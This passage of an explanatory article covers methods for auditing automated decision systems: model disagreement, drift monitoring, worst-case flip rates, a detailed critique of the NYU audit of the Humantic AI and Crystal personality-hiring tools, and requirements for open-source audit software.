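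Abstaining creates more work for whoever decides the remaining cases. On the COMPAS data, the random forests would have abstained on almost half the people. A variant that averages groups of models before checking whether they agree abstains less often, but its error rate on Old Adult was 14%. Abstention rates can also differ between groups. On Old Adult, the method abstained more often for men. If a recruiter takes weeks to reach the cases the software leaves undecided, those applicants are worse off even if the eventual decisions are better.

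Averaging without abstaining always gives an answer, but a vote of 60 to 41 is still nearly a coin toss. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) note that two small sets of models from the same training process can give different averages for people near the cut-off. All the models can also agree and be wrong. Banerjee and colleagues send a case to a human expert if the average is too close to the cut-off or if the models' outputs vary too much under small changes to the input. In their experiments, this left far fewer mistakes unreviewed than checking a single model did, with a moderate increase in reviews. They assume that the expert is always right, which is optimistic for a recruiter with many applications to review.

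Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, based on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This approach wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% for the single models they had trained without searching for smaller group differences. But it missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0% for the single models. The approach would not work for an employer with ten interview places, because moving one applicant up the ranking moves another down.

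### Repeating the audit at each site

A model can also become less reliable when an organisation uses it on people who differ from those in the training data. Bonsu (2026) examined this in intensive care in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*. He trained two models to predict which patients would die in hospital, using one database of 65,078 admissions, and tested them on patients from that database and from a second one covering 208 hospitals. For each of 158 subgroups, such as heart patients over 80, he calculated a vulnerability index that combines the models' disagreement with the death rate.

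The index uses the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Bonsu compares the two models' AUCs within a subgroup:

*D* = difference in AUC / 0.30

*S* = 1 − e^(−3 × death rate)

*V* = 0.25*D* + 0.25*S* + 0.50*DS*

If the AUCs differ by 0.06 and 10% of patients die, *D* is 0.20, *S* is about 0.26 and *V* is about 0.14. The last term raises the index most when the models disagree about a group in which many patients die.

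Across the 145 hospitals with at least 50 test patients, *V* ranged from 0.032 to 0.394. Bonsu concludes that vulnerability may differ between hospitals and advises repeating the audit at each one, because a central audit could miss a hospital where the models disagree badly.

However, the range is weak evidence of such differences. A hospital where the two models performed equally well would still have a *V* of 0.032 if about 4.6% of its patients died, so part of the variation reflects death rates. Chance also contributes, because a hospital with 50 test patients might have only five deaths, too few to estimate an AUC well. In Bonsu's simulation of groups of 25 patients with no true difference between the models, the procedure wrongly detected a difference 60.6% of the time.

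Bonsu reports other limits. One model was too inaccurate to count as a competitor under the tolerance he had set in advance, so some of the disagreement may simply come from its inaccuracy. How subgroups ranked in one part of the data had almost no relation to the size of the disagreements in another part. Only one subgroup, heart patients as a whole, had both a clear disagreement and enough data to support it.

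The advice to repeat the audit is still sensible, since an auditor cannot tell from pooled results how the software performs at a particular site. Small sites may need to collect data for longer before their results are informative. In hiring, employers learn only how well the people they hired perform, so an auditor can compare models' decisions about all applicants but can check accuracy only for those hired.

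### Watching for drift

The population can also change at a single site, which is one form of drift. In the Catalan data, 44% of the people released between 2010 and 2014 reoffended, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. A model trained on the earlier group could easily overestimate the risk for the later one. Fully checking its predictions takes years, because officials must observe people for five years before they can confirm that someone has not reoffended. Drift monitoring gives an earlier warning by comparing current inputs or scores with those from a reference period.

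One suitable statistic is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* uses to compare groups of people. To compare two periods, let *F*₀(*s*) be the share of scores at or below *s* in the reference period, and *F*₁(*s*) the share in the current one:

*W*₁ = ∫ |*F*₀(*s*) − *F*₁(*s*)| d*s*

When both periods have the same number of scores, the auditor can sort each set from lowest to highest and average the absolute differences between matching positions. If four applicants scored 50, 60, 70 and 80 in March and four others scored 50, 65, 75 and 90 in April, the differences are 0, 5, 5 and 10, so *W*₁ is 5 points. Unlike the L1 distance used earlier, *W*₁ does not compare two scores for the same person, so it can be zero even if an update has changed everyone's rank.

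Scores vary from month to month even when nothing important has changed, so the auditor can calculate *W*₁ between pairs of ordinary past months and set the alarm threshold above the largest value. For jobs that attract graduates every summer, comparing each month with the same month in the previous year is better.

When the alarm goes off, either the applicants or the software may have changed. Rescoring a fixed set of old resumes, as in the repeat tests, helps show which. If those scores have changed by no more than the noise floor, the new applicants are probably different, and the auditor should check whether the software still works for them. A large distance does not by itself show that anything is wrong. Across 156 of Bonsu's subgroups, the distance between a subgroup's patients and those in the training data was only weakly correlated with how much the models disagreed (−0.14).

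### Average and worst cases

Average-case stability describes what happens when an input changes in a typical way. Worst-case performance describes the most harmful result that any change within a stated set can produce. For a resume, the set might include a tilted scan, a blurred page and up to three spelling mistakes. If the set contains *k* changes and the auditor tries each one on *n* people,

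average flip rate = changed decisions / (*n* × *k*)

worst-case flip rate = people whose decision changes at least once / *n*

Suppose an auditor tries ten input changes on 100 people and each change flips two decisions. The average flip rate is 2%. If the same two people are affected every time, the worst-case rate is also 2%, but if each change affects different people, it is 20%. The worst-case rate is calculated like ambiguity, with altered inputs in place of competing models.

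The average is more useful than the worst case for accidental damage, especially if the auditor weights each kind of damage by how often it occurs. If 5% of applicants upload scans and scanning changes the decision for 20% of them, it changes the decision for 1% of all applicants. The worst case is more useful for deliberate manipulation, because a person who wants to mislead the software will choose whatever works best.

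A worst-case rate means little unless the report describes the set of changes tested, because adding changes can raise the rate but never lower it. Random variation also inflates the rate. If one run in fifty gives an applicant an unusual decision, ten altered versions of her resume have an 18% chance of producing at least one, even if the alterations have no effect. The auditor should therefore compare the results for ten altered versions with those from ten runs of the original.

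Testing more changes can reveal more flips but cannot prove that none remain. For that, the auditor needs an upper limit on how far the score can move. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) explains that a decision can flip only if the score moves by at least its distance from the cut-off. If no permitted change can move a score by more than two points, the worst-case flip rate cannot exceed the share of people within two points of the cut-off. The auditor can calculate this maximum rate for each group, and it will be higher for groups with a larger share of people near the cut-off. If 30% of applicants are within two points and testing has found flips for 8%, the true worst-case rate is between 8% and 30%.

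Zhang and Chu studied how the way a computer rounds numbers, which applicants never see, affects a language model's decisions. They ran the same model on 204,204 records and changed only the arithmetic. A faster but less precise setting flipped 41 decisions on one graphics chip and 39 on another. Of the people affected on at least one chip, about 38% were affected on both. Compressing a larger model had a much bigger effect on one task, raising the share of people selected from 45% to 54%. An auditor should therefore test the version that the employer runs.

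For manipulated inputs, the auditor should also measure whether scores rise or fall, because an unjustified gain for one applicant can deprive another of an interview. Each person's largest gain is the highest score among their altered versions minus their original score. The auditor can report the typical and maximum values of this gain across applicants, and how many people moved above the cut-off without any new qualification. The published report should describe the kinds of change in general terms, and the auditor should give the exact inputs only to the vendor and others who need them to fix the problem.

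## A complete example: the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

From November 2020 to September 2021, a team at New York University tested two commercial products that infer job applicants' personalities from their resumes or social media profiles. The team included computer scientists, a sociologist, an industrial psychologist and the journalist Hilke Schellmann. Rhea and colleagues devised the eight-step method for this audit. Partway through, they had to change the audit's design because of something they discovered about one product.

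### The products and their assumptions

Both products score people on DiSC, a behavioural test with four traits: Dominance, Influence, Steadiness and Conscientiousness. Crystal divides 100 points among the four. Humantic AI scores each from 0 to 10 and calls the last one Calculativeness. It also scores the Big Five, a better-studied set of traits: Openness, Conscientiousness, Extraversion, Agreeableness and Neuroticism. It reverses the Neuroticism scale and calls it Emotional Stability.

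Employers can use the scores to rank applicants. Crystal's "job fit" score compares an applicant with an ideal candidate or a job description, and Humantic AI's "match score" compares the applicant with a LinkedIn profile or a set of scores that the employer chooses.

The auditors chose these products because they return numbers, accept text that is easy to alter and take several kinds of input. There was little public evidence that either worked. Humantic AI claimed an accuracy of 80% to 100% and Crystal claimed 80%, but neither explained how it measured accuracy. The DiSC website itself said the scores were "not recommended for pre-employment screening".

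Rhea and colleagues identified three assumptions behind the products:

1. Scores stay the same across file types and other variations that have nothing to do with the job.
2. Scores stay the same across sources that the vendor treats as interchangeable, such as a resume and a LinkedIn profile.
3. Scores stay the same over time.

From these they derived five facets: file format, source, whether a resume includes a link to the applicant's LinkedIn profile, "algorithm-time", and "participant-time". Algorithm-time is when the software scores a document, and participant-time is when the person wrote it. An employer that scores one unchanged resume in March and again in April varies only algorithm-time. Comparing an applicant's old resume with a new one varies participant-time, and usually algorithm-time as well.

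### Volunteers, resumes and subscriptions

The auditors recruited 94 graduate students in data science, engineering and mathematics, aged 21 to 40. In return, the students got to see their own personality profiles. Of the 94, 89 submitted resumes, 92 gave LinkedIn addresses and 32 gave Twitter handles. The auditors prepared up to six versions of each resume:

- the original file
- a PDF
- plain text copied from the resume
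- a PDF without the person's name, contact details or social media links (the "de-identified" version)
- a Word file with the same details removed
- the de-identified PDF with a LinkedIn link added at the top

Access to both products cost about $3,000, of which $2,250 was for nine months of Humantic AI and $753.82 was for the Crystal subscriptions. The auditors' working time must have cost far more.

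One week into the audit, Humantic AI worked out that the account belonged to auditors and offered to collaborate. The auditors declined to stay independent, which meant giving up possible access to the model and its training data. They had no reason to think the company changed its software in response, but could not rule it out. If it did, it would presumably have tried to make the product look better, so the discovery casts more doubt on the tests that Humantic AI passed than on those it failed.

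### How an email address changed the design

While processing the first submissions, the auditors noticed that Humantic AI often gave a person's LinkedIn profile and resume the same scores if the resume contained a LinkedIn link. They suspected that the software was scoring the LinkedIn profile instead of the resume, and that it was storing which email address went with which profile.

The auditors submitted resumes containing both a LinkedIn link and an email address, then PDFs that were blank except for the same email address. They used only their own accounts, and email addresses that were either their own or invented. Humantic AI gave the blank PDFs the same personality scores as the resumes, and returned names, photographs and job histories taken from LinkedIn. Once it had linked an address to a profile, it gave the same scores to any later document containing that address, regardless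 of the document's other content.

Humantic AI linked one volunteer's LinkedIn profile to the email address of a reference the volunteer had listed. If that reference later applied for a job through the product, they could have received the volunteer's scores. When the auditors submitted a resume containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial", the score for the linked LinkedIn profile also changed. Someone who knew a rival's email address might have been able to exploit this. The product's opt-out form did not seem to work, since old profiles stayed on the dashboard and a new account could still generate new ones.

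The discovery undermined the first round of resume scores. Of the 84 people whose original resumes and LinkedIn profiles both had scores, 57 had a LinkedIn link in their resume, so their two scores may both have come from LinkedIn. The auditors therefore used de-identified resumes in all later Humantic AI tests, which also stopped the software from attaching altered resumes to the volunteers' real email addresses. The auditors found no sign of such links in Crystal, so they did not need to change its tests.

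But the auditors had already scored the LinkedIn profiles between late November and mid-January, and did not score the de-identified resumes until March. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) explains that the auditors could no longer repeat every experiment, so they chose to use de-identified resumes even though the scores they compared would come from different times.

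### Results

For each comparison, the auditors calculated a rank correlation for every trait. The table gives the lowest and highest.

| Comparison | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two file formats | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| Resume with and without a LinkedIn link | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Resume and LinkedIn profile | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.090 to 0.394 |
| Same file, twice in a row | 1.000 | 0.9999 or higher |
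| Same file, 31 days apart | 1.000 | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months apart | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |
| Twitter account, 7 to 9 months apart | Not applicable | 1.000 |

To pass, a product needed a correlation of at least 0.90 on every trait and no statistically significant shift in scores. Both products failed on source and on LinkedIn profiles over time. Crystal also failed on file format, and Humantic AI also failed on the LinkedIn link and the 31-day repeat.

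The auditors compared PDF with Word for Humantic AI and PDF with plain text for Crystal, because the two products accepted different file types. Crystal's scores fell into clusters. Nobody in the sample scored between 40 and 50 on Steadiness, so a small change in the input could move a person from one cluster to another. Two people scored about 30 with plain text and about 60 with a PDF, and two others moved the opposite way. These changes cancelled out, so the test for a general shift did not detect one.

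Adding a LinkedIn link to a resume changed Humantic AI's scores in a consistent direction. Median Extraversion rose from 4.14 to 6.38, and median Dominance fell from 6.90 to 5.65. Scores for seven of the nine traits shifted significantly. This would affect many applicants, since two-thirds of the volunteers in the comparison above already had a LinkedIn link in their resumes.

In the journal article, Rhea and colleagues report no significant shift in any of Crystal's scores, but one result in their appendix seems to contradict this. The *p*-value for Influence between resumes and LinkedIn profiles is 0.0012, which is below even their stricter, Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0025. The verdict is the same either way because Crystal's correlations on that facet were far too low.

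Humantic AI's perfect Twitter result may also be weak evidence of stability, because the software may have returned stored results. Every score for 21 accounts stayed the same over seven to nine months, although at least some of their owners had probably posted something new in that time. The software could still produce profiles from LinkedIn accounts that their owners had deactivated, which suggests that it kept old data. The result also leaves out the other 11 Twitter accounts, which the software labeled "thin" and returned nothing for.

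### Why Humantic AI failed after 31 days

When the auditors scored the same resumes 31 days apart, all nine of Humantic AI's correlations were above 0.95, the stricter of the two usual standards. Humantic AI still failed because its Openness scores shifted, with the median falling from 6.15 to 6.13. A change of 0.02 on a ten-point scale would not matter to an employer, but the shift's *p*-value of 0.0071 was low enough to be significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

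That verdict depended on results from other facets. The auditors corrected for 99 tests together, covering nine traits in 11 comparisons. With the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the threshold for a result rises with its rank, and 25 of the other results had lower *p*-values than this one. The threshold for Openness was therefore

(26 / 99) × 0.05 ≈ 0.013

Humantic AI failed the 31-day comparison partly, in effect, because it did so badly on the other tests. If the auditors had corrected only for the nine tests in that comparison, Openness would have ranked first, with a threshold of 0.05/9 (about 0.006), and Humantic AI would have passed. It would also have passed with a Bonferroni correction across all 99 tests.

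Two of the 89 volunteers got very different scores a month apart. Their scores had little effect on the overall correlations, but lowered the correlations for two traits to below 0.95 among the volunteers whose first language was not English. An employer would have more reason to investigate these two cases than the change in Openness.

In the back-to-back test, one person's DiSC scores changed by a total of about 0.2 points, and two people's Big Five scores changed by even less. Rhea and colleagues call this lack of exact reproducibility "particularly insidious" because it makes a system harder to audit. The differences are too small to matter to an employer, but their cause might matter. The auditors offer two explanations. One is ordinary randomness in the software, which would be harmless at this level. The other is that the model updated itself with every submission, in which case one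 applicant's resume could affect the next applicant's score.

### Gaps between runs

The strongest objection to the audit is that several comparisons did not separate the effect of the intended change from the effect of time passing. This weakens some findings much more than others.

The possibility of an update between runs hardly affects the result for LinkedIn links. The journal article states in one place that the auditors scored the de-identified resumes and the versions with links about four months apart, but its list of runs shows a gap of about two weeks. The auditors scored the de-identified resumes in late March and again in late April, with almost the same results, and scored the versions with links in between. An update could explain the difference only if it changed the scores drastically in early April and its effect then disappeared by late April.

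Crystal's low agreement between resumes and LinkedIn profiles also holds, because the auditors scored each person's two sources on the same day. For Humantic AI, they scored the two sources in the main comparison two to four months apart. But 27 volunteers' original resumes contained no reference to LinkedIn, and the auditors had scored those resumes at the same time as the LinkedIn profiles. Among these 27, the correlations ranged from −0.310 to 0.297. These estimates are imprecise because the group is small, but even for the trait with the highest correlation, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is only about 0.61.

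The Crystal file-format result is less secure because the auditors scored the PDFs between November and January, and the plain-text versions around the start of April. They argue that time was not a factor because Crystal gave identical scores when they resubmitted the plain text in May. This shows at most that the software did not change in April, and it would not show even that if Crystal had stored the April scores. It is not evidence about January to March. The stable medians don't rule out a change either, since medians also stayed about the same between resumes and LinkedIn profiles, where individual scores differed greatly.

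Crystal gave different scores to the same resumes, so it was unstable whatever the cause. If the difference came from the format, an employer could fix the problem by accepting only one format. If it came from an update, the employer would need to rescore everyone with the same version. Submitting the PDFs again in April would have shown which it was.

The LinkedIn comparisons over time are the hardest to interpret because, during those seven to ten months, students may have found internships or rewritten their profiles, and the vendors may have updated their models. Product Hunt's *Humantic AI* lists 10 August 2021 as the launch date of "Humantic AI for talent", a version for recruiters. The auditors began their second LinkedIn run on Humantic AI that day, though the launch may not have changed the scoring.

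Real edits to the LinkedIn profiles don't fully excuse the products, because the vendors were selling measures of personality and set no time limit on comparing scores. Adding an internship to a profile should not change a person's rating from dominant to submissive. The low correlations are evidence against ranking candidates scored from LinkedIn last year alongside those scored this year, but they don't show that the software scored the same profile inconsistently. To test that, the auditors would have needed to save the text of each profile and submit it again.

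### A narrow sample

The volunteers were technical graduate students at one university. Rhea and colleagues chose this narrow group partly because employers usually compare applicants with similar backgrounds. That makes the group suitable for assessing hiring for data science jobs, but the results may not apply to nurses or warehouse staff.

A uniform group can also lower correlations through range restriction. If errors stay the same size, the earlier formula shows how much more varied the applicants' scores would have to be for the weakest trait to reach 0.90:

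| Finding | Lowest correlation | Spread of scores needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal, file format | 0.822 | 1.3 times as wide |
| Crystal, resume and LinkedIn | 0.233 | 2.8 times as wide |
| Humantic AI, LinkedIn link | 0.077 | 3.0 times as wide |

Crystal could plausibly have passed the format test with a moderately more varied group of applicants. The other two results are so low that the choice of volunteers is unlikely to explain them.

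The sample was also too small to say much about subgroups. For example, the correlation over time for Crystal's LinkedIn scores, apparently for Dominance, was only 0.232 among the 53 men, compared with 0.531 for everyone. This is worth checking in a larger study, but the auditors looked at many such correlations, and some were bound to be low by chance.

### No hiring decisions and no interviews

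The auditors tested personality scores but not the "job fit" and "match" scores that employers use to rank people, because they did not know how employers define an ideal candidate or set a cut-off. They also left out the written personality profiles, which a recruiter may find more persuasive than the numbers. The audit therefore cannot show how many people lost interviews because of unstable scores.

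If an employer ranked applicants on Humantic AI's Extraversion score and interviewed the top half, adding a LinkedIn link to every resume would change the decision for about 48% of applicants. This rough calculation uses the correlation of 0.077 and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 50%. The result could be very different for an employer that combined nine traits into a match score or hardly looked at the scores.

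The auditors did not interview applicants, recruiters or the vendors' staff, a notable omission from a framework they call socio-technical. They drew their assumptions and facets from an analysis of how the products were meant to be used. That analysis relied largely on the vendors' public material, so it could not show how recruiters actually used the scores or which errors applicants feared most. By the definition used here, the audit was a technical test with a socio-technical design, and only part of a full socio-technical audit. Rhea and colleagues acknowledge the gap and warn that an external audit cannot replace an assessment of a system's impact.

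The correlations don't depend on interviews, but interviews might have changed the choice of facets. A recruiter might have mentioned that she always pastes in plain text, and an applicant might have worried more about being confused with someone of the same name. That worry would have been reasonable, because when the auditors entered celebrities' Twitter accounts, Humantic AI linked a pop star to a software engineer with the same name.

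### Could either product still be valid?

Rhea and colleagues conclude that the tools "cannot be considered valid instruments in high-stakes decisions". Low reliability only limits how valid a tool can be, so the strength of this conclusion depends on how an employer uses the tools.

Crystal's Dominance scores are a useful example. Suppose that a person has one true level of Dominance, and that the errors in the resume score and the LinkedIn score are unrelated. Then

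corr(resume score, trait) × corr(LinkedIn score, trait) = corr(resume score, LinkedIn score) = 0.23

If both scores measured the trait equally well, each would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with it. If the resume score's correlation with the trait were 0.9, the LinkedIn score's would be only about 0.26. The scores might also share errors, for instance because both respond to a job title that has nothing to do with Dominance. The product of the two correlations would then be even lower than 0.23.

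At most one of the two sources can therefore measure the trait well, and the audit does not show which, if either, does. This is strong evidence against ranking people scored from resumes alongside people scored from LinkedIn profiles, which both products allowed. It is weaker evidence against using only one source. If an employer had removed all links and email addresses and given Humantic AI only resumes in a single format, the scores would have been fairly consistent over a month, but the audit does not show whether they measured personality.

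That would still be a poor reason to use them. The vendor of a hiring test should have to show that the test works, and neither company had published enough evidence for an outsider to check its accuracy claims. Rhea and colleagues also only assumed, for the sake of argument, that personality is measurable and predicts job performance, so even a perfectly consistent DiSC score might not help an employer choose better staff.

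### After the audit

Rhea and colleagues posted a preprint in January 2022 and revised it in April. The journal version, published that September, has the same results but adds code for the multiple-testing correction, lists Underwriters Laboratories as an additional funder and softens some of the wording about the Big Five. The conference paper, published in August, condenses the eight steps into four.

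Stoyanovich (2023), the computer scientist who was the audit's senior author, cited it in a comment to New York City on its rules for hiring software. She argued that tools that don't work waste employers' money and make them miss good candidates. She asked for labels that would tell applicants, both before screening and after the decision, which factors a tool uses. The city's law requires employers to tell applicants about a tool before it screens them, but the bias audits under the final rule only compare selection rates or scores between groups. In ADM+S Centre's *AI personality tests for hiring are here. Now what?* (2024), Stoyanovich said that the products "do not live up to their own expectations" and criticised the law for covering only a narrow kind of bias.

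Neither vendor seems to have responded publicly to the audit, whereas Talenteria replied to Privacy International's findings about its CV screening in 2026. A blog post that Humantic AI published in April 2022, three months after the preprint, suggests one reason why resumes and LinkedIn profiles produced different scores. It describes a correlation in the company's models between agreeableness and the number of recommendations a person has given on LinkedIn, which a resume does not contain. The company adds that this is one of hundreds of factors and has a tiny effect, but if many of the others are also specific to LinkedIn, the two sources would be unlikely to produce the same score.

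Humantic AI now focuses on sales and calls its product the "World's First Buyer Intelligence Platform", though its summary of its services still lists recruiting teams among its customers. There is no evidence that the audit prompted this change. The summary also mentions a page where people can report a wrong profile. Confusing two people matters less when a salesperson chooses the tone of an email than when an employer chooses whom to interview. In a comparison dated October 2026, Humantic AI claims a "validated accuracy" of over 87%. Even if that figure is correct for the profiles the company tested, it does not show whether a resume and a LinkedIn profile now give the same result. Crystal still offers employers a quick view of a candidate's "personality fit".

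Later research found similar problems in a different tool. OwnYourAI's *In the Blink of an AI* describes a study in which researchers twice asked Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, to infer personality and intelligence from the same 406 LinkedIn profiles. The correlations between the two rounds ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across traits, so none reached 0.90. Copilot is a general-purpose assistant, so these results do not show how Humantic AI or Crystal would perform today.

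Anyone who repeats the audit could avoid most of its weaknesses by scoring every version of a person's resume and a saved copy of their LinkedIn profile on the same day, then scoring them all again a month later. For the 89 people who submitted resumes, six resume versions and one profile each would require 623 submissions per product in each round. They should also create a new account with new email addresses and check for hidden links between documents before submitting any volunteer's data.

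## What reusable open-source audit software needs

Scoring 623 files on one product twice, a month apart, produces more than 1,200 results that someone has to match to the right person, document version and date. An auditor who does this in a spreadsheet will probably make mistakes, and the next auditor will have to start from scratch. Software can do the matching and the statistics. If it is open source, meaning that anyone may read, change and reuse the code, outsiders can also check how it calculated the results.

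### The library behind the personality audit

Rhea and colleagues turned their method into an open-source library, a collection of code that other programs can use. It has three parts. The ADS class (short for automated decision system) obtains the scores, the Treatment Generator produces the altered inputs, and the Auditor class compares the results. An audit of file format would look roughly like this, with invented function names:

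```
system     = ADS(account)                # the only part that deals with the vendor
treatments = TreatmentGenerator(to_pdf)  # makes the altered version of each resume
auditor    = Auditor(metrics, pass_marks)

for person in people:
    control[person]   = system.score(person.text_resume)
    treatment[person] = system.score(treatments.apply(person.text_resume))

auditor.test(control, treatment)         # correlation, and any general shift
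auditor.distance(control, treatment)     # how far the scores moved
auditor.split(control, treatment, by="first language")
auditor.plot(control, treatment)
```

The first line hides how the scores are obtained, which could be through a program that queries the vendor's API (a channel through which programs exchange data), a script that clicks through the vendor's website, or a file of scores that someone copied by hand. The other parts receive only the scores, so an auditor who moves on to another product rewrites only this part.

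The work in the second line is harder than it looks. Software can convert plain text to a PDF, but in the audits of Humantic AI and Crystal, people made the treatments by hand. Removing every name, address and link from 89 resumes with different layouts requires a person to do it, or at least to check the result.

The last four lines do what the auditors did in their analysis. The plot shows jumps in opposite directions, like those in Crystal's scores, that the test for a general shift misses. The library also includes a baseline that guesses at random and a third audit that uses synthetic data.

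This outline scores each file once, so it cannot measure the noise floor. The published design doesn't cover failed queries, so a PDF that the product cannot read might stop the program or silently remove a person from the results. It is also built for numeric output, which leaves out written personality profiles. The library accompanied a 2022 paper, so before building on it, an auditor should check when the code last changed and whether anybody answers bug reports.

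### What tools auditors already have

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations who build or use them. They counted anything that helps with an audit as a tool, including checklists, databases and statements of principle, and sorted the tools into seven stages of work.

| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
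|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 |
| Standards | Decide what to judge a system against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get data through channels the operator runs | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the operator | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a system's behaviour | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present the results to other people | 2 |
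| Advocacy | Press for change afterwards | 13 |

The counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools belong to more than one stage. The paper gives slightly higher counts for most stages elsewhere, but the imbalance is clear in both sets. Only 8% of the standards tools contain any code or data, and 75 are statements of principle or similar documents. Both communication tools visualize datasets. Ojewale and colleagues found no registry where auditors could publish their reports and read one another's.

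A stability library belongs in the performance analysis category. Most of the many tools there measure accuracy, explainability or fairness, and Ojewale and colleagues note that they often don't test whether the system works at all. Popularity is also a poor guide to a tool's quality. The most popular performance tool on the code-hosting site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, but the paper cites researchers who argue that people easily misuse it.

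Many of the auditors had built their own software. One said that trying to use existing tools "would just complicate that process". Another found that the team's findings carried more weight inside the organisation because the team ran the testing infrastructure and nobody could easily get a second opinion elsewhere. That influence is a good reason for the team to build its own tool, but the difficulty of checking the findings doesn't give anyone else a good reason to trust them.

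Much of the work was collecting and understanding data. A journalist said that custom scrapers, which copy data from websites, "break all the time". A government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant. The survey found no tools designed to help auditors manage or process data.

Ojewale and colleagues searched for tools mainly in English and recruited interviewees through their own professional networks in North America and Europe. The search ended in September 2023, so the counts are out of date. It also covered only publicly listed tools, so the share that is free and open source (77.9%) is probably higher than the share among tools auditors use in practice.

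### What practitioners want an audit to cover

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of needs. The researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew from them 43 "meta-requirements", which describe what any framework for auditing robustness should support, whatever its methods. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each one on a five-point scale, and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree".

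These are the requirements that bear most directly on software:

| Requirement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Work with the system's existing interfaces, data formats and infrastructure | 88.3% |
| Log the evidence needed to diagnose failures | 84.4% |
| Let users configure tests, thresholds and reports | 83.6% |
| Make tools and results usable by their intended audience | 81.3% |
| Keep the audit affordable, quick and scalable | 79.7% |
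| Use common or comparable tools | 78.1% |
| Provide dashboards and visualisations | 76.6% |

Using common tools had the lowest average rating of all 43 items (3.90 out of 5). The comments suggest this was because several practitioners objected to making everyone use the same tools, although practitioners did want results they could compare. A shared log format might meet both needs by letting auditors use different programs and still compare their data.

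Practitioners also added a 44th requirement that the literature review had missed. An audit should identify the outside models, data and services that a system depends on, and state how lack of access to them limits the conclusion. In recruitment software built on another company's language model, that model is often the component most likely to change without notice.

The ratings are a poor guide to what to build first. Agreement ranged only from 71.9% to 88.3%, and respondents could agree that logging is good without giving anything up. Even in a random sample of 128 people, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points, and this sample was far from random. About 8% of the 1,720 people invited replied. Of the 128 whose answers counted, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and only a third reported taking part in robustness auditing or assessment. The literature search required words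 such as "practitioner" and "interview", so it may have missed technical studies. The consulting firm Deloitte provided some of the funding but, according to the paper, had no role in the research.

Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the list makes audits better. The list is still useful for spotting omissions. They advise toolmakers that software for robustness testing is not enough for an audit unless it also links the claim being tested to the settings, system version, evidence, findings and any retest. In the file-format example, a reader should be able to trace the sentence "8% of decisions changed" back to the 16 applicants and the date on which the product scored each file.

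### What happened when researchers tried out a framework

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) proposed an assurance process and tried it on two real systems. They use "assurance" for an evaluation that examines both how people built and deployed a system and what it produces, and that aims to improve the system. Their five design requirements are that assurance should examine both process and outcomes, cover every stage and everyone involved, give clear instructions, recommend specific improvements, and have evidence that it is usable and effective.

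Few tools meet the last requirement. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 tools and found mention of any usability or effectiveness check for only 36.3%, even though they counted hypothetical case studies as checks.

The prototype consists of four documents: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a grid that grades each practice from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a report template. Kim and colleagues first applied it to a company's document-tagging tool, interviewing four employees and revising the prototype as they went. They then interviewed seven people about a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. Six outside experts also commented on the framework.

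The interviews uncovered problems that no stability test could have found. The company had built the tagging tool without properly consulting its intended users, which one designer described as "building something that no one was asking for". The company never deployed the tool. In the housing project, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

This is early evidence, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They applied their own framework, one of the two systems had already been shut down, and they did not collect data, code or model results. The pilots therefore tested the interviews but not the assessment of outcomes, where audit software would help most. The researchers also did not interview anyone who needed housing. One end-user found the questions far removed from her usual way of thinking and doubted that people seeking housing would understand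 them at all. An expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment. A US standards agency and PricewaterhouseCoopers, an accounting firm that could sell such assessments, sponsored the research centre that funded the work.

The lowest of the framework's four overall grades, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", is worth copying into software. Many programs would leave a blank when access is inadequate, and a hurried reader might take that for a pass.

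### Connecting to systems with different kinds of access

A reusable library should work with a customer account, a file of old decisions or a model on the auditor's own computer. The ADS part can support all three if it declares what it can return: a score, a category, a decision, text or nothing. The library can then work out which metrics are possible. If a product returns only decisions, the library can calculate a flip rate but not an L1 distance, and the report should list the distance as "not tested: no scores available". If the auditor has only a file of old decisions, the report should give every treatment test a similar label.

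Auditors should also be able to add their own inputs, treatments and metrics without editing the core of the library. Interviews by Ojewale and colleagues suggest that people otherwise give up and write new software. Each treatment should come with a record of who checked it and what they found.

Text outputs need to be sorted into categories as an extra step. The auditor could have people sort the written profiles by rules fixed in advance, without showing them which profile came from the control. A language model could sort them faster but would add noise of its own, so the library should pass each profile to the model twice and report how often the category changes.

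### Keeping a record of every query

The loop in the first outline needs the most repair. A safer version submits each control twice and the treatment once, in random order, and saves something whatever happens:

```
jobs = shuffle(control_1 + control_2 + treatment, seed=plan.seed)

for job in jobs:
    try:
        answer = system.score(job.file)
        status = "scored" if answer.has_score else "no score"
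    except Error as problem:
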